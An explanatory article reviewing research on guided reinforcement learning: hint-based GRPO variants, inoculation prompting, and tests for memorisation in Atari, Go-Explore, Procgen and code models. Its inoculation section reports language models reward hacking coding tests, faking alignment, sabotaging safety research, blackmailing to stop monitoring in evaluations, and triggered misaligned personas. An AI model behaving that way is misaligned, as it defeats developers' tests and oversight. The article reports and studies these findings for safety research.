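| GRPO with the full solution always visible | 1.0% |
| GRPO plus imitating the reference solutions | 12.8% |
| RGPO without checking the hinted solutions | 12.8% |
| RGPO | 99.5% |

The 1.0% is what a policy would get by guessing among the 100 possible answers. In another version, the program always showed the full solution but still checked and imitated the results with the hint removed. The resulting policy solved 71% of the hard training problems and 1% of the new ones, so it had memorised answers.

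RGPO needed to imitate only 7.4 successful hinted solutions per run, on average. But in Phan and colleagues' simulation, the same eight kinds of difficult decision appear in many problems by design, so one good solution helps with all the others. Real problems may have less in common.

On real mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored an average of 26.8% when trained with RGPO, compared with 19.7% with GRPO. About 20% of the training examples came with hints in the second pass through the data and about 15% in the third.

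Phan and colleagues also compared a model trained with RGPO with one that had the full solution beside every problem during training. They tested both models with correct hints, without hints and with misleading hints. The misleading hints contained shuffled reasoning and a note that the model could use it if it was helpful.

| Test condition | Always hinted | RGPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct hint | 95.2 | 93.8 |
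| No hint | 33.6 | 38.4 |
| Misleading hint | 20.4 | 25.5 |

The always-hinted model did slightly better with correct hints and clearly worse without them, as one would expect if it had learned to read answers off the hints. Early in training, it also wrote very short solutions that still earned high rewards, which fits this explanation.

Phan and colleagues also conclude that RGPO is more resistant to misleading hints, but their results don't support this. Misleading hints lowered the always-hinted model's score by 13.2 points and RGPO's by 12.9. RGPO's lead is about the same with misleading hints as with no hints, so it seems to be better at solving problems but just as easy to mislead.

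### When the benefit did not last

Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* includes a less encouraging experiment on physics problems, using an 8-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length. Given eight attempts at each of the 160 hard training problems, the model had solved at most 16 of them.

Yang supplied the *setup* of each problem, meaning the physical principles and quantities a solver must identify before doing any algebra. One version put the setup in the prompt as a hint. The model clearly used the hint, since a measure of the setup claims in its work rose from 55% to 92% during training. But on 87 hard problems held out from training, it scored only 1 point higher than a model trained without hints (95% interval: −1 to 3 points). Ordinary reinforcement learning had raised the score on those problems from 16% to 26%.

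Other ways of supplying the setup did no better. The model scored 5 points lower with a teacher's full derivation than with ordinary training, and 3 points lower when it had to write out the setup itself. Yang also tried rewarding good setups directly, but the model learned to exploit the scoring program.

A further test suggests that so little carried over because the model got better at the problems where it earned rewards, but not at physics in general. Yang trained the model repeatedly on 60 hard problems, and its success rate on them rose from 10% to 28%. Its success rate on 293 other hard problems did not change, and neither did its score on the held-out problems.

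### Why the studies disagree

Yang's experiment was much smaller than the others. It ran for at most 60 updates and used each problem about twice, with one run for each way of supplying the setup. Liao and colleagues and Xia and colleagues trained for 500 updates and used each problem about four times. Yang estimates that the smallest gain the test could detect was roughly 3 points, about a third of the gain from ordinary training. Several of the gains in the other studies are smaller, so the test could have missed a similar benefit.

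The tests also measured different things. Yang looked only at hard problems, to find out whether the model had gained new knowledge. The other studies averaged over benchmarks that include many easier problems, where a model can improve by becoming more reliable at things it could already do. A hint could help with this without teaching the model anything new, and HiLL's reward even favours such hints.

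Another possible explanation is the limit on solution length, which was about 8,000 tokens in three of the studies with positive results and 4,096 in RGPO's tests on text problems. Yang found that, in other models, much of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning under a tight limit came from finishing within it. The comparisons between hints and GRPO don't separate this effect from better reasoning, so it isn't clear how much each contributes to the gain.

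The starting models also differed. Yang's had already learned to reason at length, while most of the others were ordinary chat models. SAGE helped the weakest of its three models the most. A model that fails on 40% of its training problems can gain more from hints than one that fails on 1%.

Two published models, QuestA and KnowRL, were trained with hints at a larger scale, for at least 2,000 steps each. QuestA's training put part of a reference solution in every prompt, and KnowRL's added relevant facts to about four prompts in five. On Yang's harder set of 671 physics problems, these two had the highest reach (success where the starting model always failed) of the 20 models, but it was at most 1.8 percentage points. KnowRL also trained on QuestA's problems, so either the hints or the choice of problems could explain their lead.

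## Telling a model how to regard its training task

Hints like those in KnowRL's prompts help a model solve a problem. Other text in a training prompt doesn't help it solve the problem but changes what it learns from earning the reward.

Suppose a language model earns a reward whenever its program passes a set of tests. It can pass by ending the program with a success signal before any test runs. This is *reward hacking*, earning the reward in a way the designer didn't intend, as the bicycle agent did by riding in circles. A designer who can't close every loophole can add a sentence to each training prompt that permits or even requests the exploit, then remove that sentence after training. The designer hopes the model will learn the exploit as a response to instructions rather than as its normal behavior.

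Researchers call this *inoculation prompting*. Two groups published papers on it in October 2025. Both used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates fixed example answers without a reward. Later studies applied it to reinforcement learning.

### Capital letters without Spanish

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers to math problems written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model used both Spanish and capitals even in unrelated conversations. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish" and the test prompts did not, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model still tended to answer in Spanish but without the capitals.

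Tan and colleagues then tried the method on *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues described earlier in 2025. A model trained on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, may also start giving harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. They used three sets of examples: insecure code, reward hacking, and odd tastes in art and music (such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos). All three caused some emergent misalignment. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the training prompts greatly reduced it, but the models kept the narrow habits.

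The wording of the instruction mattered. For insecure code, an instruction saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error also worked. A similar instruction that mentioned code but not errors didn't work, and neither did a meaningless string of characters.

### Four flawed sets of examples

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the unwanted behaviour itself. Each of their four datasets taught a useful skill together with a bad habit.

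| Training examples | Instruction during training | Result without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the test shown | Make the code work only on that test | More correct programs, less cheating |
| Restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance means a high score | Give reviews about ambiance higher scores | Recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Praise for users whose math is always right | Behave as if the user's solution is correct | Less agreement with wrong solutions |
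| Persuasive but abusive replies on Reddit | Write a mean reply | Less abusive replies |

In the coding test, every training example showed cheating. Two of the four instructions still produced a model that wrote more correct programs than before training, probably because the examples also taught it Python syntax and how to follow instructions. Unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid the language C#, worked much worse. So did telling the model that reviews mentioning shoe size had higher scores.

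Small changes in wording could matter a lot. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong solutions, but changing "behave" to "respond" removed much of the effect. A later paper, *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, rebuilt this test to prevent shortcuts and found that inoculated models rarely corrected the user, so a model that stops praising a wrong answer may still not give the right one.

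Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing an instruction by testing, before training, how strongly each candidate brings out the bad behaviour. In four tests, the correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the behaviour and how well it worked was between 0.57 and 0.90. The method failed in a fifth test, where the untrained model ignored the instructions.

### Anthropic's study of reward hacking

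In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about possible exploits, either in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's real coding environments, which were vulnerable to those exploits.

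The model learned to cheat on the tests, and its behaviour also got worse elsewhere. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged research on AI safety and pretended to share its developers' aims. None of the training tasks had directly rewarded these other behaviours.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises Anthropic's attempts to prevent reward hacking from leading to wider misalignment. Ordinary safety training afterwards removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. Telling the model during reinforcement learning that reward hacking was acceptable reduced the misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model still learned to cheat. Anthropic has since started using this method, called inoculation, in training its Claude models.

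MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried the opposite instruction, telling the model not to cheat. This delayed the cheating but increased the misalignment that followed. One plausible reason is that a model rewarded for cheating despite a ban also learns to disobey.

### Why permission might limit the damage

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model less. Suppose a model uses an exploit in 2% of its attempts and trains until it does so in 99%. The odds rise from 1:49 to 99:1, a factor of 4,851. If an instruction raises the starting rate to 90%, the odds have to rise only 11-fold. A smaller change leaves less to carry over to prompts without the instruction.

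MacDiarmid and colleagues' explanation depends more on what cheating means. In human writing, cheating tends to go with other bad behaviour, so a model that learns to cheat may pick up other bad traits too. Telling the model that it may cheat breaks this association.

The controls with unrelated instructions support both explanations, because they show that an instruction has to describe the behaviour to work well. In another test, Tan and colleagues taught a model that "Bob" answers in Spanish and "Alice" answers in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than an instruction to use capitals. Some of Wichers and colleagues' results fit less well. Three instructions made a model agree with users much more but did little when used in training. An example of a cheating program worked well in training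 even though it hadn't led the untrained model to cheat.

Another, simpler explanation is that the model ties everything it learns to whatever text is always in the training prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested this in seven setups based on the two October papers. In five of them, irrelevant text, such as a fact about the planet Venus, also suppressed some of what the model had learned. In six, the inoculation instruction weakened the desired trait as well as the undesired one.

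Using thousands of rewordings instead of one fixed sentence usually restored the wanted trait, but in most setups it also increased the unwanted one. An instruction can also be so complete that the model already does exactly what the examples show and has nothing left to learn. Each result comes from a single training run on a fairly small model. Riché and Warncke still think that, when inoculation works well, most of the effect comes from the instruction's meaning.

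### How the behaviour comes back

If a model learns to associate a behaviour with the instruction, similar text may trigger that behaviour later. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The model behaved well with no system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). But with harmless system prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", it gave misaligned answers the original model did not give.

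In the most extreme case, researchers trained models on 90 harmless answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner, all in an unusual format. After ordinary training, a model asked its name in that format answered that it was Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" largely stopped this in nine of ten runs. When the researchers then added the instruction to the prompt, those nine models identified themselves as Hitler nearly 100% of the time, so inoculation had strengthened the behaviour in that context. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often triggered it. After training with a different instruction, only prompts very similar to that instruction triggered the behaviour.

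These tests used supervised fine-tuning, mostly on answers the model had not written. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, which usually include its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested both differences. They trained models to give wrong answers to trivia questions with an instruction to do so, then asked about other subjects with the instruction still in place. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's wrong answers, and 11.6% after training on its own. After training on its own answers, instructions similar or opposite to the training instruction no longer had any effect.

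For DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning reduced the rate to 3.1%, from 6.3% for the same answers with the reasoning removed. Dubiński and colleagues compare the 3.1% with 18.4% in an earlier experiment, which is a less fair comparison. Both differences may help explain why Anthropic's results were better, although nobody has yet tested thoroughly for hidden triggers after full reinforcement learning.

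### Replications with reinforcement learning

Two groups repeated Anthropic's experiment with models that anyone can download, and got different results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found that their models learned to cheat but did not consistently become misaligned. They compared six wordings of the prompt on a model with 7 billion parameters. It learned to cheat under all six, soonest when asked to and latest when told not to. Inoculation prompts had no clear benefit, and misalignment was highest with them on two of the tests.

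That comparison used one run per wording. It also used a KL penalty, which Golechha and colleagues suspect reduced the misalignment. When there is little misalignment, it is hard to tell whether an instruction prevents it.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and five runs for each condition. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests wrong, so the model had to cheat to pass. Some prompts added that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case". The misalignment tests included a chance to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system and a chance to frame a colleague. Models that learned to cheat without permission became more misaligned, while those that learned to cheat with permission scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

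These two studies measured the spread of misalignment, but results for the cheating itself are just as mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated in nearly every attempt while training with an inoculation instruction, and almost never after it was removed. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models still cheated in 23% to 45% of attempts, depending on the system prompt, compared with about 50% for an untreated model under the prompt used in training. The results varied widely between runs. The paper's own method, PPR, suppressed cheating more reliably.

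### Changing where the permission appears

Permission to cheat can make a model cheat sooner and more often, which wastes training. An attempt that earns its reward by ending the program early gives the model no practice at programming. If every attempt in a GRPO group does this, the group gives no learning signal.

One variant, *recontextualization*, avoids asking for the bad behaviour when the model writes its attempts. Dubiński and colleagues describe a version by Azarbal and colleagues in which the model writes under a prompt that discourages cheating, then trains as if the prompt had permitted it. This creates a mismatch between the prompts used for writing and training, as removing a hint before an update does. MacDiarmid and colleagues rewrote the prompts of finished attempts to permit cheating and trained a model to imitate those attempts, but misalignment still spread.

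*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels training examples by how they are evaluated, so that the model can learn how weak feedback relates to the behaviour the designer wants. Its evidence so far comes from two small experiments.

Jose and Stastny tried to give a model permission to reward hack before reinforcement learning began. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model's answers then favored reward hacking, even when challenged, but learning to cheat made it more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

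Other documents, which linked reward hacking to a particular view of ethics, did shift the model's ethical answers after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one. They used only one model, and they trained it on fairly little text, so more training might work better.

### Fixing the reward instead

Jose and Stastny also trained models in a version of their environment with the loopholes closed. These models had low misalignment scores, like the inoculated ones, and did not learn to cheat. Where a designer can find and close the loopholes, doing so is better than inoculation because it leaves no learned cheating for a later prompt to trigger.

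Finding exploits takes continuing work. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to repair bugs in public software but looked up the published fix. Its developers screened the environments for exploits, audited them throughout training and added examples of the model recognising and correcting its faulty reasoning. *IR³* (2026) tries to repair the reward itself by separating the part that encourages exploits from the rest. Training can then ignore that part, subtract it or cap it with the same kind of adjustable multiplier used for the delivery robot's damage limit.

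Inoculation takes much less work, but the designer still has to foresee the problem well enough to describe it. A broad statement that reward hacking is allowed can cover exploits nobody has found, though Jose and Stastny cite earlier work in which complex behaviour needed more specific instructions. Wichers and colleagues found that two of their six inoculated models became more willing to misbehave on request. Early tests also suggested the protection may weaken with longer training.

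Anthropic uses inoculation and has also updated its training environments. It suspects that the updates are why biased reasoning has become less common in its models, but warns that reducing reward hacking is getting harder.

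## Testing whether the agent learned or memorised

A high score doesn't show whether an agent has learned a skill or stored a sequence of moves that happens to work. In the maze, the wall-follower and the robot with a memorised route looked equally good until somebody moved a wall. Researchers test for memorisation in much the same way, by making a change that a skilled agent could handle but that would cause a stored sequence to fail.

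### An agent that ignores the screen

The Atari 2600 console had no way to generate random numbers, so in the original software for Atari experiments, every game began in the same state and the same joystick moves always led to the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this. It keeps a tree of everything it has tried and the points each branch earned. It replays the best sequence so far, with an occasional random move to look for a better one. Because nothing varies, it needs to try a move only once at each point in the game to record the result.

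In an earlier evaluation, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games. Machado and colleagues then compared it with DQN, DeepMind's neural-network agent for Atari games, using *sticky actions*. At every frame, the game had a 25% chance of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the previous one.

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
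|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without randomness, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, it scored less than DQN in every game. Both agents also trained with sticky actions, so the Brute had a chance to adapt but could not.

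A repeated action spoils a stored plan only where the plan called for a change. If the game has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action at each step, and every action in a 100-step plan differs from the one before, the plan runs exactly as intended with probability 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion. An agent that watches the screen loses much less. If it chooses an action once every four frames, a choice has no effect only if the game repeats the old action on all four, which happens 0.4% of the time. Usually the new action just starts a frame or so late, and the agent can correct for that at its next choice.

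Sticky actions are a weaker test when the plan rarely changes direction. The six-move route through the maze (one east, four north, one west) changes direction only twice, so a robot that blindly follows the list of moves would still complete it 56% of the time. Moving a wall is a better test there.

Other ways of adding randomness have problems. Many researchers used to make the agent wait for a random number of frames, up to 30, before the game began. Machado and colleagues point out that this has no effect in Freeway and that the game is still predictable after the wait, so methods like the Brute still do well. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones is more disruptive. In Q\*bert, where the character hops around a pyramid, one wrong move can send it over the edge. With sticky actions, the agent can choose a different action before it gets there.

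Skilled agents may also lose points when the controls become unreliable, because the game is harder, so a small drop in score is not a sign of memorisation. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) found in *Dopamine* that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both DQN and a stronger agent called Rainbow, but Rainbow stayed ahead.

### Go-Explore

Some systems memorise first and learn afterwards. The best-known is Go-Explore, which Uber's AI lab announced in the blog post *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018). Points are so rare in Montezuma's Revenge that ordinary agents seldom leave the first room.

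In its first phase, Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, with the best sequence of moves leading to each. It picks a situation, loads a saved game from that point, makes random moves and adds anything new to the archive. This phase uses no neural network, and its result is a stored sequence much like the Brute's. In the second phase, a network learns to play from these recordings. It starts near the end of a recording and, once it succeeds often enough, starts further back. The game begins with a random wait during this phase, so the network cannot succeed just by repeating the recorded moves.

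Go-Explore also needs a rule for deciding which situations count as new. One version shrank the screen to a grid of 11 by 8 grey pixels and treated screens that looked the same at that size as one situation. Another used facts that the designers had chosen, namely the character's position, the room, the level and the number of keys held. The final agents averaged 35,410 points with the first rule and 469,209 with the second. The previous record was 11,347.

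Irpan (2018) objected in a blog post the next day. He considered it a minor issue that the headline scores relied on the designers' knowledge of the game. Uber had also tested its agents only with random waits, while the record it compared them with came from a test with sticky actions. His main concern was that both phases loaded saved games, which the rival methods did not do and many real tasks do not allow. Lehman and colleagues say that loading saved games solved the first level 45 times faster than replaying the moves.

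Irpan also doubted that a network could always repair a plan found without randomness. He imagined an archery game with two targets, one with a tiny bullseye worth 100 points and one with a wide bullseye worth 50. Without wind, the best plan is to aim at the tiny one. If the archer in strong wind hits the tiny bullseye 20% of the time and the wide one 80%, aiming at the tiny one earns an average of 20 points and aiming at the wide one earns 40. But an agent that learns from recordings made without wind will keep practising the shot at the tiny one.

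Within weeks, Lehman and colleagues answered the objection about testing. They first tested their existing networks with sticky actions, then trained new ones with sticky actions in the second phase.

| Test | Designers' facts | Shrunken screen |
|---|---|---|
| Random wait at the start | 469,209 | 35,410 |
| Sticky actions, no training for them | 72,543 | 19,540 |
| Sticky actions, after training with them | 281,264 | 33,836 |

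(Lehman and colleagues give the two scores in the middle row in the opposite order. This is probably a slip, since otherwise one set of agents would have doubled its score when the game got harder.)

The original networks depended heavily on precise timing, but training removed most of that dependence. Some agents also did more than repeat their recordings. In Pitfall, another game with rare rewards, one agent learned from a recording worth 22,505 points and scored as many as 64,616.

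Lehman and colleagues defended the use of saved games, arguing that a designer who has a simulator should use it, since only the final agent has to cope with randomness. They proposed separate benchmarks for methods that face randomness only in testing and methods that also face it in training. A later paper, *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), gives some support for relying on a simulator. It used Go-Explore to train a simulated robot arm to put an object on a shelf, with a reward only for success. The arm succeeded in 99% of trials, while a standard algorithm found no rewards in a billion frames.

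Ecoffet and colleagues tested all their Atari agents with sticky actions. Without game knowledge supplied by its designers, Go-Explore beat the average human score in all 11 of the difficult games they focused on. The final networks scored higher than the first-phase recordings in seven of these games, the same in one and lower in three. The largest proportional drop was in Gravitar, from 13,385 to 7,588. The drops may mean that some recordings relied on moves that only work without sticky actions, but this is only a rough check because imperfect training could also lower the scores.

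Go-Explore also has a version that loads no saved games. Instead, a network learns to return to earlier situations by playing, with randomness throughout training. With the designers' facts, this version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 1,731,645 for the version that loads saved games. The network was still improving when training stopped, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the saved games helped. Even the lower score was more than eight times the previous record under sticky actions, so Go-Explore's success did not depend entirely on a predictable game.

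The finished agents therefore pass the test that the Brute failed. Irpan's strongest objections were about how much help Go-Explore had, not whether its agents had memorised their moves.

### Levels the agent has never seen

Sticky actions change the timing of a game but not the layout of its rooms. An agent that handles a late jump well can still fail in a room that is arranged differently. Researchers therefore began building games in which a program generates the levels, so they could train an agent on some levels and test it on others.

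*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested this with a game called CoinRun. Nine agents trained for the same number of steps, each on a different number of levels, and then played new levels from the same generator. Agents that trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on the new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. So even a few thousand levels may not be enough to stop an agent from learning features of particular levels instead of how to play.

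A follow-up, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), extended the idea to a set of games called Procgen. It recommends training on 500 levels of each game, which is close to the number at which agents start to do better on new levels. In most of the games, agents still scored much higher on their training levels than on new ones. In some games the gap was small only because the agents played badly on both, so a small gap is a good sign only if the scores are also high.

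Both benchmarks sort levels into seen and unseen, but the same generator produces both kinds, so the benchmarks can't show how far a skill extends beyond that generator's levels. A more recent test for language models measures this by changing each training problem a little at a time.

### Five distances from a training problem

In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 64 competitive programming problems. They tested it on tasks at five distances from each training problem.

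| Distance | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Can a girl cross a two-row maze as cells turn to lava and back? |
| 1 | The answer must be in C++ instead of Python | The same maze |
| 2 | The story also changes | Can a trolley reach its depot as segments of two railway lines close and reopen? |
| 3 | A different problem from the same broad family | What is the fewest buses needed to get between two cities? |
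| 4 | A different problem chosen without regard to the original | Is there a path of exactly k edges after someone adds an edge to a tree? |

The maze and railway problems have the same solution and the same tests, so a program that solves one also solves the other. A language model wrote the new stories, and a second model checked each one by solving it from scratch. Before training, the agent solved 22% to 29% of the problems at every distance, so differences after training are mostly not due to some sets being harder.

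Longer training tends to raise scores at every distance, so one method may have better final scores on new problems just because it has learned the training problems more thoroughly. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues saved each model at regular intervals and compared versions that did equally well on the 64 training problems. They call this *matched memorisation*, although a model can also get better at the training problems by learning a real skill.

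These scores were measured when each trained model solved about 60% of the original problems. Each score is the average success rate over eight attempts per problem.

| Training | Steps | Original | C++ | New story | Same family | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26% | 24% | 29% | 24% | 22% |
| GRPO | 170 | 60% | 54% | 38% | 33% | 35% |
| Imitating reference solutions | 900 | 61% | 41% | 31% | 19% | 22% |
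| Imitating its own correct solutions | 250 | 60% | 40% | 34% | 29% | 31% |
| Self-distillation | 60 | 61% | 51% | 40% | 13% | 16% |
| GRPO with pseudocode hints | 70 | 60% | 57% | 38% | 23% | 27% |
| GRPO with key-idea hints | 60 | 60% | 56% | 35% | 22% | 29% |

GRPO improved the model at every distance, while imitating reference solutions helped with the C++ versions but hardly at all beyond them. When the model wrote C++, 17.6% of its programs failed to compile after imitation training, compared with 5.5% after GRPO. This suggests that imitation had partly taught it the surface form of Python solutions.

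The imitating model had also tied its choice of algorithm to the wording of the problem. On the original problems, the untrained model used the wrong kind of algorithm in 116 failed attempts, the GRPO model in 44 and the imitating model in 62. With the new stories, these counts rose to 177, 125 and 172. The imitating model had learned which algorithm suits a maze with lava, but had not learned to recognise the same problem when it was set on a railway.

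A model that imitated its own correct solutions did better on problems less similar to the training problems than one that imitated the reference solutions. In self-distillation, the model learns to write, without seeing the reference solution, what it would have written if it had seen it. This worked well on the closest variants, but on the other problems the model did worse than before training.

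### What hints did to transfer

The last two rows of the table show results for the kind of training hint that SAGE and HiLL provide. One set of hints outlined the algorithm in pseudocode, and the other named the key idea. With hints, the model reached 60% on the original problems after 60 or 70 steps instead of 170. It did about as well as plain GRPO on the C++ versions and new stories, but scored 10 or 11 percentage points lower on problems from the same family and 6 to 8 points lower on unrelated ones.

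Zhang and colleagues conclude that hints speed up learning but narrow what the model learns. But part of the difference may come from training length, because the hinted models had far fewer updates and some of what models learn from plain GRPO may take time. The appendix gives scores at other points in training, so readers can compare the models after similar numbers of steps.

| Training | Steps | Original | C++ | New story | Same family | Unrelated |
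|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60 | 41% | 34% | 32% | 24% | 29% |
| GRPO with key-idea hints | 60 | 60% | 56% | 35% | 22% | 29% |
| GRPO | 120 | 51% | 46% | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| GRPO with key-idea hints | 110 | 70% | 63% | 42% | 21% | 30% |

After 60 steps, the hinted model was well ahead of the unhinted one on the closest variants and about level on the distant problems, so the hints had done almost no harm. By 110 to 120 steps, it was 12 points behind on problems from the same family but still level on unrelated ones. The evidence that hints narrow learning therefore comes mainly from same-family problems, one of the five distances tested.

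That distance has only 64 problems, so 12 points is about eight problems. The measurements are also somewhat noisy. The untrained model scores 22% on unrelated problems in one of the paper's tables and 19% in another.

Zhang and colleagues repeated their main comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model and with 256 training problems, but did not include the hints in either check. With 256 problems, GRPO and imitation performed about equally well on distant problems, so results from 64 problems may not hold for larger training sets. All the problems came from competitive programming.

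How they gave the hints may matter too. They don't mention fading the hints or saving them for problems the model had failed, which are precautions used in HATCH and RGPO. Their result is a reason to test for narrower learning when using hints, but it doesn't show that every kind of hint causes it.

### A procedure for testing a guided agent

Together, these experiments suggest five tests for an agent that trained with guidance.

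| Test | If the agent still does well | If it does worse |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the guidance | It can work alone | It depends on the guidance, at least partly |
| Replace the guidance with a wrong version | It ignores guidance or checks it | It follows guidance without checking |
| Perturb the environment | It reacts to what happens | It may be following a stored sequence |
| Vary the problem | Its skill extends at least that far | Its skill stops short of that distance |
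| Compare it with an unguided agent that has the same training score | The guidance did not narrow what it learned | The guidance may have narrowed what it learned |

Passing the first test doesn't show that an agent has learned, because a robot that has memorised a list of moves needs no help either. An agent that fails the test may still have learned something. On the larger maps, Huang and Ontañón's agents did far better after their mask was removed than agents that had trained without one. An agent's score without guidance should therefore be compared both with its own score with guidance and with the score of an agent trained without guidance.

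For the second test, the right baseline is the score with no guidance. An agent that does worse with a wrong hint than with a correct one may only have lost useful information. If it does worse than with no hint, the hint has misled or distracted it, as happened to both models Phan and colleagues tested. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check on the untrained model by showing it a solved example before each problem. It solved 65% of the original problems with the matching example, 26% with no example and 21% with a random one. Testing with irrelevant text of the same length would help show whether the agent was misled or distracted.

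A perturbation should be small enough for a skilled agent to cope with, and the easiest way to check this is to run a reference agent alongside. In Asterix, sticky actions reduced DQN's score by 11% and the Brute's by 96%. Timing also matters. Adding the perturbation only after training tests the finished policy, while adding it during training tests whether the method can learn a better one. Go-Explore's agents without the designers' facts lost 45% of their score when the perturbation was added only after training, but 4% when it was added during training.

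It helps to test the agent on problems that differ from the training problems to varying degrees, and to run each test before training as well as after. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, self-distillation would have looked nearly as good as GRPO if tested only on the C++ versions, and harmful if tested only on unrelated problems.

For the last test, the designer saves copies of both agents throughout training and compares copies that have equal scores on the training problems. Comparing the agents after equal numbers of training steps is also useful. If the guided agent is behind only when training scores are equal, it may need more training. If it is also behind after the same number of steps, the guidance is the more likely cause.

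None of the five tests can detect hard-coding. The wall-following robot would pass the first four in any suitable maze. Running the system with an untrained policy and the guidance still in place shows how much of the behaviour the designer supplied. An untrained OpenAI Five would lose its matches, but it would still buy its items in a sensible order because a script chooses them.

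## Deciding how much guidance to allow

Tests can measure how much an agent relies on its guidance, but how much reliance is acceptable depends on what the designer wants to claim.

Suppose a company trains delivery drones with a filter that overrides any move likely to cause a collision. If the company claims that its drones fly safely, the filter is part of the product, and the tests should include it. If it claims that the trained policy can avoid collisions, it can use the filter in training but has to switch it off for the test. If it claims that its learning algorithm can learn to avoid danger in any setting, even using the filter in training undermines the claim, because people had to define the danger and the right response beforehand.

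| Claim | Acceptable help in training | Acceptable help in testing |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm is general | Only help that would be available for most other tasks | The same |
| The model is capable | Any, if disclosed | Only what the claim mentions |
| The product works safely | Any | Everything that comes with the product |

So the same filter can spoil a research result and be a condition for selling the drone.

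### What the MineRL contests banned

The MineRL contests, held from 2019 to 2021 at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, focused on general algorithms. Teams trained agents to get a diamond in the video game Minecraft. The agent started in a random place with nothing and had to chop wood, make a wooden pickaxe, dig stone with it and work up to an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds. Each attempt lasted at most 18,000 steps, or 15 minutes of play.

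The organisers shaped the reward themselves. A log is worth 1 point, a wooden pickaxe 8, an iron pickaxe 256 and a diamond 1,024, and an agent that obtains all twelve items on the list scores 1,571. Each item counts only once per episode, so an agent can't collect the same reward in a loop, as the bicycle agent did. Teams also received over 60 million frames of recorded human play, but they could use only 8 million steps of the agent's own play, about 444 full episodes.

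Under the original rules (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2021, *NeurIPS 2019 Competition*), every entry had to train a model, and no part of that model could be a hand-written policy. For the final round, the organisers retrained each entry from random weights in a version of the game with unfamiliar textures and altered actions.

The ban on hand-written policies was hard to enforce. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) explains that limits on training time and steps are easy to check because they are numbers, but deciding whether someone has hard-coded a behaviour takes judgment. For example, teams could not program an agent to switch between policies according to how many logs it had, but they could restrict its actions if the restriction was the same in every state. Teams asked many questions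 about the rules, and a committee spent longer than expected reading code.

Teams heavily used the help that the rules still allowed. All of the top nine reduced the set of actions, for example by removing ones that expert players almost never used. The best entry scored 61.61, and no team obtained a diamond.

### Scrambling the game

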